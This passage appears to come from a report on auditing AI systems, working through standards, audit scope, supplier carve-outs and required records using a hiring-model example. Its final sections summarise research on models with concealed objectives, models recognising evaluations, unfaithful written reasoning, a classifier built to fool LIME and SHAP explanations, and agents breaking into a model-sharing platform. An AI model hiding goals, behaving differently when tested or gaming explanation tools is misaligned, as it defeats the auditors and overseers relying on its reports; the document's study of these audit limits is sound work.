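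AIUC discloses its commercial interest and recommends that banks be free to use any equivalent method. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers "can itself become a source of correlated false confidence". Schellman's chief executive credits the standard to a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders, which would limit one company's influence over the drafting. However, security leaders have more reason to care about leaked data and hijacked agents than about rejected applicants. Anyone can read the published requirements and object to them, but outsiders have more difficulty judging the tests, which AIUC runs itself.

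### The German auditors' standard

IDW PS 861 is a March 2023 standard from the Institute of Public Auditors in Germany (IDW). Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* describes it as a set of criteria that lets auditors examine AI systems uniformly. Auditors base their reports on ISAE 3000, so the standard adds AI criteria to a general framework, which is close to what Brown recommends.

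Its starting point is the company's own objectives for its AI. Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* explains that a company derives these from its strategic goals, taking account of ethical values and the law, and pursues them through principles, procedures and organisational measures. An employer's objective might be to treat women and men evenly in screening, with a tolerance of 0.80. The practitioner would then need sufficient appropriate evidence that the system served this objective.

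The employer supplies any number in that engagement. Another employer could choose 0.90 for the same kind of model, and a practitioner might well find both sets of criteria suitable. IDW PS 861 adds a common list of things to examine, so two German practitioners should at least look at the same parts of a system. They could still disagree about how much evidence each part needs.

### Control catalogues

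A control catalogue is a long list of safeguards, often with instructions for checking each one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives such instructions for auditing companies that develop models, based on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Control DSP-24 requires training data that suit the model's intended use and comes with 18 checks for the auditor. One is whether the company uses metrics such as demographic parity, which compares groups' selection rates, or equalised odds, which compares their error rates. Another is whether the company has "identified and addressed" differences in performance between groups.

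Under the second check, an auditor who found a ratio of 0.60 and no attempt to improve it could report a failure. But the guidelines do not specify how large a difference needs addressing or how much improvement is enough, so at a ratio of 0.78, auditors might disagree about whether to accept the company's explanation.

Variation between uses does not explain every number missing from the guidelines. Another control covers techniques that protect personal data during training, including differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. This limit is expressed as a number, epsilon, which has an exact mathematical definition. The auditor verifies that the company defines and tracks metrics of this kind, but the guidelines give no maximum for epsilon. They also give no sample size when they tell the auditor to select a "representative sample" of models and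 confirm that each went through bias assessment before release. The guidelines tell auditors to apply professional judgement and adapt their procedures to current practice.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, whose German initials are also BSI, gives more detail on testing methods. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) sets criteria for testing AI in banks and insurers, suggests methods and tools for testing the system and its documents, and describes a process for applying them. According to a guide of the same title by the consultancy d-fine, the catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including fairness and robustness. The office published a second catalogue, for federal government bodies, at about the same time, according to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025).

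A suggested test method narrows the practitioner's choices more than an instruction to check for a policy does. Two practitioners who use the same method on the same data should get similar figures, which is part of what makes criteria reliable. Advisori's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector* (2025) also reports that the catalogue expects banks to measure bias against defined thresholds. This is a requirement on results, since a model can miss the figure its bank has committed to, but it is limited because another bank may commit to a more lenient figure.

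Other German bodies are adding more detail. *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* (2025) is a free 35-page specification from DIN, the national standards institute. A catalogue could refer to a document like this instead of inventing its own measures.

### European standards for the AI Act

The European standards could matter most, because companies will be able to use them to show that they comply with the law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk and sets general requirements for it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act.

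The Act is stricter about testing than most of the standards above. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider of a hiring model must choose a metric and a threshold before the test, which rules out calculating six fairness metrics and keeping the best. The evidence includes dated and signed test reports in the system's technical documentation. But the Act doesn't set the threshold or the number of cases a test needs.

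The standards could close that gap for at least some uses, but they are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's two main standards organisations, to deliver them by April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, was prEN 18286 on quality management, which deals mostly with how a provider organises its work. Other drafts cover bias and robustness. Also in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A finished standard creates no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it.

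The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, largely because the standards were not ready. Much published guidance predates this proposal, so the current consolidated text of the Act is a more reliable source of dates for planning an audit.

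The Act also gives independent auditors a smaller role than its reputation suggests. A provider of a hiring model assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. A European standard on bias would specify what that provider should measure, and an assurance practitioner could use it as established criteria. But most providers could comply without hiring a practitioner.

### What kind of requirement dominates

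| Standard | One requirement | Evidence | Number | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Outside testing for hallucinations | Testers' report, with repairs and deadlines | Every three months; no pass rate | Testing |
| IDW PS 861 | The system serves the company's AI objectives | Whatever is sufficient and appropriate under ISAE 3000 | Any set by the company | Depends on the objective |
| AI Controls Matrix | The developer uses fairness metrics | Records that it does so | None | Existence |
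| German finance catalogue | Bias measured against thresholds | Technical tests and documents | A defined threshold | Result |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Tests against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Dated and signed test reports | Set by the provider | Result |

Most requirements in these standards are existence requirements, including 44 of the 51 in AIUC-1 and most of the checks in the Alliance's guidelines, where the usual instruction is to verify that a policy, process or record exists. The result requirements in the table need a level to be judged against, but none specifies a fairness or accuracy figure that every system of a given type must reach.

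The label "purpose-built" can therefore mislead, because many of these requirements resemble those of an IT audit, with AI as their subject. For the misuse of an agent in cyberattacks or to cause mass casualties, AIUC-1 relies mainly on test results from the underlying model's developer, so a vendor that built its agent on someone else's model can meet these requirements with that developer's report. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the evidence on safety and society, because documents alone can satisfy the requirements in those areas.

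### What a dedicated standard adds

Even so, purpose-built standards improve on ISAE 3000 alone in some respects. For example, shared criteria can spare practitioners from assessing a new set for every engagement. They also help users, since a recruitment agency that has learned to read one AIUC-1 report can read the next.

Purpose-built standards also set a minimum for evidence. AIUC-1 requires a vendor whose agent generates text to have had an outside test for hallucinations in the past three months. A weak test can satisfy this requirement, but the vendor must still produce findings that a buyer can ask to see. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

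The best argument for a dedicated standard is that it would limit auditors' discretion over how much evidence is enough. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. An auditor who insists on 9,500 applications from each group may lose the work to one who accepts 400.

Suppose the model's true ratio is 0.75, a breach of the 0.80 tolerance, and 36 per cent of men pass. A practitioner who samples 400 women and 400 men, and accepts any sample ratio of 0.80 or more, will pass the model about 27 per cent of the time by chance. If five practitioners each drew a sample, there is a nearly 80 per cent chance that at least one would pass it. A vendor that could arrange trial runs before signing a contract could then hire a practitioner whose sample passed the model. If a standard required the lower end of the 95 per cent interval to lie above 0.80, each practitioner's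 chance of passing the model would fall below 1 per cent.

A standard would require careless competitors to use such a rule, which careful practitioners would use anyway. But this argument supports only standards that contain a decision rule or something equally firm. An instruction to verify that the vendor uses fairness metrics does not change the 27 per cent figure.

### The precedent of ISSA 5000

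Supporters of a separate AI standard can cite ISSA 5000, the IAASB's sustainability assurance standard, which applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. When the IAASB wrote it, the board had evidently concluded that a general standard could be usable and still omit too much. That answers the claim that ISAE 3000 makes any further assurance standard unnecessary.

The comparison with sustainability assurance fails because AI has no comparable set of reporting standards for fairness. ISSA 5000 sets out how practitioners should examine a sustainability report, while other bodies decide what the report must contain and how companies should measure it. When the IAASB issued ISSA 5000, companies could already use several established sets of reporting standards, and a tonne of carbon dioxide meant the same thing in all of them. An equivalent standard for AI would improve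 planning, evidence-gathering and reporting, but practitioners would still have to find a fairness measure and a tolerance elsewhere.

ISSA 5000 does not prescribe sample sizes either. It gives practitioners more detailed requirements for their subject but still relies on their judgement about how much evidence is enough. It is a precedent for writing a separate AI assurance standard, but it gives little reason to expect that standard to specify a number for sufficient evidence. ISSA 5000 is too new to show whether a dedicated standard makes practitioners' conclusions more consistent.

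### Weak methods and ageing texts

Critics worry that early standards will entrench weak methods. If a standard had made ToxiGen compulsory, vendors might have trained their agents to do well on it and neglected harms it does not measure. AIUC avoids this by offering the benchmark as an example, and the Alliance does so by telling auditors to adapt. But both texts stay flexible by leaving open the choices that matter most for sufficiency, so they cannot exclude weak methods.

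References to specific editions go out of date. AIUC's July 2026 requirement on resistance to attack cites, as an example, a 2023 list of attack types from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, although the company's own submission cites the 2025 edition. The slip does little harm because an auditor can accept the newer list. It would matter more if the list were compulsory, because a vendor could then pass by defending only against the attacks of three years earlier.

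*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that simply producing more auditing standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them. It instead proposes a standing board to develop audit methods and keep revising them as AI changes, so that ageing standards are updated rather than abandoned.

This answers the objection about ageing well, though it makes the choice of owner more important. AIUC has a commercial interest, but it already revises its text quickly. It merged two requirements into others in the first quarter of 2026 and issued another release in July. The AICPA has an established process but moves more slowly, and its October 2026 draft would take over a year to become compulsory. A standing board would need to be both fast and independent, and someone would have to fund it without gaining control over it.

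Lists of attacks go out of date within months, so a board could keep them in an annex that it updates every quarter. The main text could hold rules that need less frequent revision, such as the requirement that the lower end of a confidence interval clear the tolerance.

### The two routes begin to merge

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It is in a pilot phase before its 2027 launch.

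Licensed accountants carry out SOC 2 examinations under established rules for independence and reporting, but SOC 2 does not require any test of an agent's behaviour. AIUC-1 includes quarterly tests, but the company that owns the standard also accredits its auditors. Combining the two could bring the tests under stronger professional discipline, provided that the accountants examine how AIUC ran them and do not simply attach the results. The combination would still lack a pass rate, because neither standard specifies one.

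Other bodies have made similar combinations. IDW PS 861 already adds AI criteria to ISAE 3000. The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* from BSI, the German security office, adds criteria on robustness, data quality and bias to BSI's general minimum requirements for cloud security. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began listing AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, even though it has its own controls matrix. A vendor may therefore no longer have to choose between an adapted framework and a purpose-built standard, but it will still have to decide which agent, tools and uses the combined report covers.

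## Deciding what lies inside the audit

An audit boundary specifies which components, uses and period an audit covers. The employer's narrowed claim about its hiring model sets part of this boundary by naming version 4 of the model, the first half of 2026, completed applications and customer-service posts. It leaves open whether "the model" includes the program that reads the CVs, the recruiters who act on the scores, or the developer of the underlying language model. A practitioner has to settle these points before collecting evidence, because two accurate audits of the same employer could reach opposite conclusions if they set different boundaries.

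### Model, system or organisation

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of audit. A model-level audit examines what a model can do and how it behaves. A system-level audit examines the arrangements around the model, such as access controls and monitoring. A governance-level audit examines who has the authority to approve, escalate or stop the model's use. The paper was written for developers of the most advanced models, whose main worry is catastrophic misuse, but the levels also apply to hiring.

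At the model level, a practitioner could run version 4 on stored applications and draw conclusions about its scores. At the system level, the practitioner would follow applications from upload to invitation and could determine who got interviews. An audit of the organisation might establish that a named manager reviews the pass rates and can withdraw the model, which is useful evidence about oversight but doesn't support any conclusion about the pass rates.

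Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most expensive of the three and governance-level audits as the cheapest. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. If they are right, an employer that wants the cheapest audit report will tend to buy the kind with the least evidence about the model's decisions.

### Four good components

Suppose four components handle each application in turn. One program extracts the text of the CV, another matches it to the job's requirements, the model scores the match, and a fourth program sends invitations to everyone above the cut-off. Tested separately, each component handles 99 per cent of its cases correctly. If the components fail independently, the chance that all four succeed is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96 per cent. Out of 10,000 applications, about 394 go wrong somewhere, compared with 100 in any single component. If the employer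 had promised to handle 98 per cent of applications correctly, the system would miss that target even though every component exceeded it.

Whether or not the four components fail independently, the system's success rate lies between 96 and 99 per cent, provided that each component keeps its 99 per cent success rate on the material it receives from the one before. The rate is 99 per cent if all four fail on the same CVs and 96 per cent if no two ever fail on the same CV.

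That proviso is the weak point, because someone who tests the matching program alone will probably give it clean text. If its success rate falls to 90 per cent on the jumbled text that the extraction program produces, the system's rate drops to about 87 per cent. Component tests would also miss some faults entirely. For example, the extraction program might write dates with the day first while the matching program reads them with the month first. Both programs meet their specifications, but a candidate who left her last job on 3 November appears to have left it in March.

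A practitioner can catch these problems by submitting whole applications and comparing the final results with the correct ones. Component tests are still useful for locating a fault, but good reports on four components don't show that the whole system works well.

### Recruiters behind the model

The people who use a model's output can change the result as much as any program. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the model recommends 300 of each. Recruiters then review the list, and may reject people the model recommended and invite people it didn't.

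| | Women | Men | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Recommended by the model | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Recommended, but rejected by a recruiter | 60 | 30 | |
| Not recommended, but invited by a recruiter | 10 | 60 | |
| Invited to interview | 250 | 330 | 0.76 |

A practitioner who audits only the model's recommendations can truthfully report equal selection rates. But at the interview stage, the ratio of selection rates is 0.76, below the tolerance of 0.80. Recruiters overrode the model in only 160 of 2,000 cases, so the employer could also accurately say that they follow it 92 per cent of the time.

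Overrides can open a gap or narrow one. In either case the practitioner needs the model's output and the list of invitations, and ideally a record of who changed what. Some researchers have included staff decisions in the scope of their work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the August 2026 literature review on auditing whole AI systems, describes one study of a child welfare tool whose risk scores staff could accept or override, and another of how social workers adjusted their own risk assessments after seeing an algorithm's.

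### What the research on system audits contains

The review takes its model of an audit from aerospace. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The review attributes the crashes mainly to failures of integration: Boeing updated the control software without adequate review of how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors. From established practice in the industry, the review derives three conditions for an audit:

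1. The auditors are independent and external.
2. They follow a systematic, traceable process under a standard or certification scheme.
3. They test at the level of the requirement, so that a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

The reviewers screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treated the integration of a system's parts as central to the audit. This selection almost guaranteed that the documents would meet the third condition, and nearly all did. But one study of skin cancer classification software was presented as a system audit and used only model-level measures, such as the share of real cancers the model caught.

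Most of the audits failed each of the other two conditions. Most had no external, independent auditor, and about two-thirds (38 of the 58) were only concepts or proposals. Fewer than 5 per cent, or at most two documents, cited an established standard or certification.

These figures describe research more than commercial practice. The searches covered mainly academic databases and excluded ISO and IEEE standards. They also ended in November 2024, before AIUC-1 existed, so the figures can't show how auditors work under it. But the figures suggest that anyone drafting a standard for system-level audits will find few tested methods to borrow. Only four of the 58 documents assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to make and change decisions. Oversight is the quality at issue when recruiters override a model.

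### Uses, populations and versions

The employer also has to choose which jobs and applicants the claim covers. A broad claim can hide gaps within particular jobs, even though it may look more demanding than a narrow one. Suppose that in customer-service posts the model passes 1,200 of 4,000 women (30 per cent) and 720 of 2,000 men (36 per cent). In warehouse posts it passes 50 of 500 women (10 per cent) and 500 of 2,500 men (20 per cent). Women do worse in both, and the ratio of their pass rate to men's is only 0.50 in warehouse posts. Yet across all posts the model passes 1,250 of 4,500 women and 1,220 of 4,500 men, a ratio of 1.02. The gap disappears because most of the women applied for the posts with the higher pass rate.

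For this employer, it makes sense for the practitioner to examine both customer-service and warehouse posts and report the results separately. Examining only the customer-service posts would provide no evidence about the warehouse. The combined figure includes the warehouse data, but a practitioner who looked only at that figure would miss the gap.

Limiting the claim to completed applications also has a drawback. If the online form fails for people who use screen readers, they give up before the model scores them, and the selection rates will look the same as if they had never tried to apply.

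Practical obstacles sometimes limit what an audit covers. In an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, which the review discusses, the researchers examined one product and left out the company's other tools because they could not get access to them. They stressed that auditors should be clear about what they are not auditing. Such an audit provides evidence about one product but doesn't show how it works in combination with the others.

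"Version 4" also needs a definition. If the employer lowers the cut-off score in April, more people get through even though the model file is the same. The version should therefore cover the cut-off, any written instructions to a language model, and the program that reads the CVs. The parties should also fix the audit period before anyone calculates the results, since an employer that has seen its monthly figures could choose dates that leave out the worst months.

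### Including a supplier or carving it out

Many AI products depend on another company's model. Accountants have long dealt with a similar dependence on payroll firms and data centres, and they have two ways of treating a supplier's system. Both are defined in ISAE 3402, the international standard for reports on controls at service companies. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces the standard's text. The standard covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, but SOC 2 examinations use the same two methods.

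Under the inclusive method, the company's description of its system covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the practitioner tests them. The supplier has to accept many of the same responsibilities as the company, including giving the practitioner information and access to staff. According to the standard, the method is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it.

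Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier's services but excludes its controls, and the practitioner does not test those controls. The description must still list the types of controls the company expects the supplier to have, as Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains. The practitioner also tests how the company monitors the supplier, which may involve only checking that someone read the supplier's assurance report.

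METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses Amazon Web Services for hosting. Its public *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) names Amazon as an outside supplier and refers to complementary controls at Amazon. A model developer may also count as this kind of supplier if its model powers part of a service, according to the audit firm Linford & Co.

But a model developer can affect applicants' scores in a way that a hosting company usually doesn't. Moving the hiring vendor's software to another data centre should leave the scores the same, while a change to the language model underneath it may alter every score. The developer's own SOC 2 report might show that it approved and recorded the model change properly, but the report would contain nothing about women's pass rates at the vendor's customers.

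With a carve-out, the employer therefore relies on the vendor to notice the change and test for its effects. The inclusive method would let the practitioner examine how the developer tests its releases and warns its customers. This evidence is better but still doesn't settle the fairness claim, because a developer that serves thousands of businesses is unlikely to test each release on this vendor's applicants. A small vendor is also unlikely to have the bargaining power to get the inclusive method into its contract with the developer.

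The choice between the methods matters less when the claim concerns outputs. A practitioner cannot carve the developer's model out of a selection rate, because every score has passed through that model. Measuring the invitations therefore tests the model together with everything else that affects them, and the practitioner does not need to visit the developer.

The practitioner does need the date of any change to the model. Suppose the developer replaces its model halfway through the period, and the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.70. If the number of applicants and the men's pass rate are the same in both halves, the ratio for the whole period is 0.825. The claim passes, although the ratio for the model now in use is well below the tolerance. Under either method, the practitioner should report results separately for each version of the supplier's model.

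Research offers little guidance on this kind of chain. Only about a quarter of the documents in the review discussed the involvement of outside vendors. Those that dealt with general-purpose models usually assessed the developer's risks and the customer's risks separately, and developers and customers rarely worked together to trace the whole chain.

There can be a similar gap on the customer's side. A vendor's audit usually stops where its customers' recruiters take over, and the vendor may assume that those recruiters use the scores properly. ISAE 3402 calls measures that a company expects its customers to take "complementary user entity controls". If the company's description relies on any, the practitioner must state that the audit did not evaluate them. An employer that reads this statement should understand that the vendor's audit did not cover overrides by the employer's own recruiters.

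### Asking stakeholders what matters

Few clients could afford an audit of everything, so practitioners need a way to choose what to include. One option is a materiality assessment, which companies use in sustainability reporting to decide which topics to cover. Materiality here means how much a topic matters to the people concerned, whereas in the audit of a figure it means the size of an error.

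In *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) adapts the method to AI. The auditor first studies the client and its system, then chooses a perspective, such as that of the business or the people whose data the system processes. The auditor asks stakeholders with that perspective to rank seven themes and keeps the highest-ranked for the audit. Sewandono wants the auditor to run this process because a client could limit the audit to its system's known strengths.

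Sewandono tried the method on Public Eye, a system that counts people in camera images at four places in Amsterdam so that city staff can prevent overcrowding. Twenty visitors to one of the sites ranked the themes, and the audit kept the top three: privacy, transparency and fairness. The exercise stopped before anyone gathered evidence, and the city did not take part, so it shows only that the method can produce a list of questions.

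The list omits the largest theme, technical robustness and safety, which had 80 of the 245 audit questions Sewandono had compiled. The three chosen themes had 76 in total. The omission is serious because a crowd counter that misses people in the rain could leave staff unaware of a dangerous crush. Visitors can reasonably rank privacy first without knowing how often the counter is wrong.

The ranking also depended on who answered. The five frequent visitors to the area ranked robustness third, while the 15 occasional visitors ranked it fifth. If only the frequent visitors had been asked, the audit would have included robustness. Sewandono acknowledges that auditors may have to weight groups differently and leaves the weights and the cut-off to their judgement. Stakeholders' rankings are useful for finding concerns that an auditor has overlooked, but a low ranking is a poor reason to drop a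 known risk.

### Following the system's life cycle

By contrast, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets a default boundary that covers the whole life of a system, from the decision to use AI, through data collection, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. The assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities the system affects. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then rates about 40 topics on both the team's process and the outcome.

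The lowest-rated stage determines the overall rating, so excellent documentation can't compensate for poor testing. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't account for how faults accumulate. A similar rule applied to the four components above would give the system 99 per cent, the score of its weakest part, when the true figure is about 96 per cent.

Kim and colleagues piloted the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had built and already withdrawn. The project had problems that a test of the model's accuracy would have missed. One of the four employees interviewed, who had a leadership role, attributed the project to the firm's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. Leaders had gone ahead with little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users,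 and one designer recalled "building something that no one was asking for".

The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed, an end-user, wanted concrete information about the model's effects on the people it served but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and no one could fully remember the early decisions.

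The pilots therefore support an audit boundary that includes the reasons for building a system and the people who use it. They provide no evidence on whether either system was fair or robust, because the researchers did not collect data, performance results or documentation. The researchers also did not interview anyone from the affected communities, such as people seeking housing. Under the framework's rules, an assessor with so little access would probably have to give both systems the lowest rating, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".

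The six experts who reviewed the framework mostly found it comprehensive, but three wanted changes for companies that use another company's model. They suggested adding a role for "integrators" and skipping or replacing some stages. The hiring vendor would need these changes because it took no part in collecting the data or training the language model it rents. A life-cycle boundary works best when one organisation controls the whole cycle.

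### Rules a standard can fix

Standards already limit how far a client can narrow an audit. ISAE 3402 requires practitioners to decline work whose scope is so narrow that the report is unlikely to be useful. If the client asks to change the scope partway through, the practitioner must be satisfied that the change is reasonably justified. Dropping a control objective because it would probably lead to a modified opinion is not reasonably justified. The client may have reasonable grounds to exclude a supplier if it cannot arrange access to it, so an AI developer that supplies the client and refuses access can end up outside the audit without breaking any rule.

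A standard can also remove the client's choice about whether to include suppliers. In a SOC 2 examination, management chooses between the inclusive and carve-out methods. In the AICPA's examination of a company's cybersecurity risk management, the description must cover all the controls in the programme, including those that third parties operate, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022). An AI standard could require the same for controls that model developers operate, though some vendors would then be unable to get an audit.

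Other rules would be easier to adopt because they don't depend on what the AI does. A standard could require a list of every program, person and supplier between the application and the decision, showing whether the audit covers each one. It could require the parties to fix the audit's boundary before seeing any results. It could also adopt the aerospace condition that claims about a system need tests of that system.

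What an audit should cover depends on who or what makes the final decision. If an employer's software rejects applicants automatically, a fairness audit of interview selection can stop at the software's decision, but if recruiters make the final choice, the audit has to include them. A standard could require the audit to extend to the decision that affects the applicant, but a practitioner would still have to find out who makes that decision in practice, since it may not be the person named in the employer's procedures.

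## The records and access an audit needs before it can start

The auditability threshold is the minimum set of records, data and access that a practitioner should have before giving a conclusion. For example, if an employer kept only a list of the people it interviewed, nobody can find out who really makes its hiring decisions. ISAE 3000 contains a general version of this rule, since practitioners may accept an engagement only if they expect to be able to obtain the evidence they need, but it doesn't list that evidence for an AI system.

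### What the threshold would contain

An audit first needs a statement of the claim it will test. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain that auditors can evaluate evidence of robustness only after someone has specified the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the acceptance level. They derived 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them; 81 per cent of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components that outside suppliers control. The study measured opinion and did not test the requirements in a real audit.

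For the hiring model, a threshold might add five items to the claim. Most existing requirements for these items come from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Item | What nobody can conclude without it | Nearest existing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | Anything, because no result would prove the vendor wrong | ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria |
| Version identifiers | That the results belong to the version in the claim | The Act requires technical documentation to give the system's version |
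| Decision logs | That applicants received the outcomes the employer reports | The Act requires systems to record events automatically |
| Data lineage | That the training data came from where the vendor says | The Act requires providers to deal with the origin of their data |
| Test data not used in training | That the model will do as well on new applicants as it did in the test | The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation |
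| Means to rerun tests | That an outsider would get the vendor's test results | The Act requires signed test reports, but no way for a private auditor to repeat the tests |

The items an audit needs from this list depend on the claim. The employer's claim about interview rates from January to June concerns the past, so a practitioner can test it with a complete decision log that identifies the version, without training data or reruns. To test a claim that the model stays accurate on badly scanned CVs, the practitioner needs unseen test data and a way to run the model. A standard that required every item for every engagement would exclude some employers whose claims a practitioner could test.

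The Act requires companies to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but six months can be too short for an audit. If a practitioner arrives in August to examine the first half of the year, an employer that keeps logs for exactly six months will already have deleted its January records. A log with only an applicant number, a score and a date shows only that the model produced a score. To trace the decision, the practitioner also needs the model version, the CV as the model received it, the cut-off in force and any change a recruiter made. The log may also lack the applicant's gender, which is a problem specific to fairness claims.

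Data lineage is a record of where data came from and how people altered them. It matters partly because a model can do well on cases it has already seen. Suppose a vendor tests its model on 1,000 CVs, of which 400 were also in the training data. If the model scores all 400 correctly, and 80 per cent of the other 600, the vendor will report 88 per cent accuracy, although new applicants can expect 80 per cent accuracy. Without lineage records, the practitioner cannot tell which 400 to remove and may have to collect new CVs.

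A vendor that rents a language model doesn't have these records for the developer's training data. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must keep their model documentation current and preserve it for at least ten years after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also give companies that build on the model the necessary documentation within 14 days, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. The documentation should help the vendor establish which model it was using in March, but it is unlikely to show whether a particular CV was in the training data.

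### Queries, weights and documents

A practitioner with good records still needs some access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. This is enough to test some claims. For example, an auditor could submit 500 CVs twice, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and a consistent difference in the scores would have to come from the names. Queries are much less effective at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, an auditor who submits 1,000 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

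White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. An auditor can use these to search for inputs that cause failures, or to retrain a copy of the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. The weights contain no information about how recruiters use the scores.

Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and internal test results, and in practice it often includes conversations with staff. A practitioner with this access might find that the vendor ran six tests and published only the best result. But a practitioner who has only read the vendor's documents has not observed how the model behaves.

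Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors limited to queries can't search thoroughly for failures or reliably explain the ones they find. They wanted auditors to also have white-box access to the system's internals and outside-the-box access to information such as its training data and documentation. They said developers could guard against exposing company secrets with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as secure rooms on their own premises.

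Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the point a year later in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment was small and can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, but the result is what Casper and colleagues would have predicted.

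The timing of an auditor's access can matter as much as its depth. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version a developer saves shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers, so it has an interest in wider access, but its argument holds for claims about the risks of building a model. It applies less to the employer's claim, which concerns only the version that scored the applicants.

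Regulators may soon have all three kinds of access to general-purpose models. The AI Act lets the European Commission examine these models through automated queries and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, reported in April that draft rules would extend this to weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's employees have. These powers belong to the Commission, so a practitioner working for an employer gets only the access that the contracts with the vendor and the developer allow.

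Even when auditors have full access, a model's behaviour in tests may not represent its behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### Explanations and interpretability

A vendor that refuses access to its model may offer explanations instead, such as a chart in which experience drives the scores and gender has no effect. LIME and SHAP, two common tools for making such charts, change an applicant's details and measure how the score moves. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this method. They built a classifier that judged real people by race but applied a harmless rule to the altered cases, which it could detect because they look different from real ones. The tools then produced explanations in which race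 seemed not to matter.

Language models can also write out their reasoning, but it may not be a complete record of why an applicant failed. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested how complete such reasoning was by adding hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is old, and the figure may not hold for current ones, but a practitioner would still need to run a similar test on the current model before treating its reasoning as complete.

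Interpretability research uses a model's weights and activations to try to work out what the model is computing. Its value as evidence depends on how often the method is wrong. Suppose a tool searches hiring models for signs that they infer gender. In trials, it finds 80 per cent of the faults that researchers planted and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound models. If one model in five has the fault, an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 20 to 67 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about 5 per cent. These results would be useful evidence, provided real faults resemble the planted ones. A practitioner needs both error rates to judge how strongly a clean result counts against a fault.

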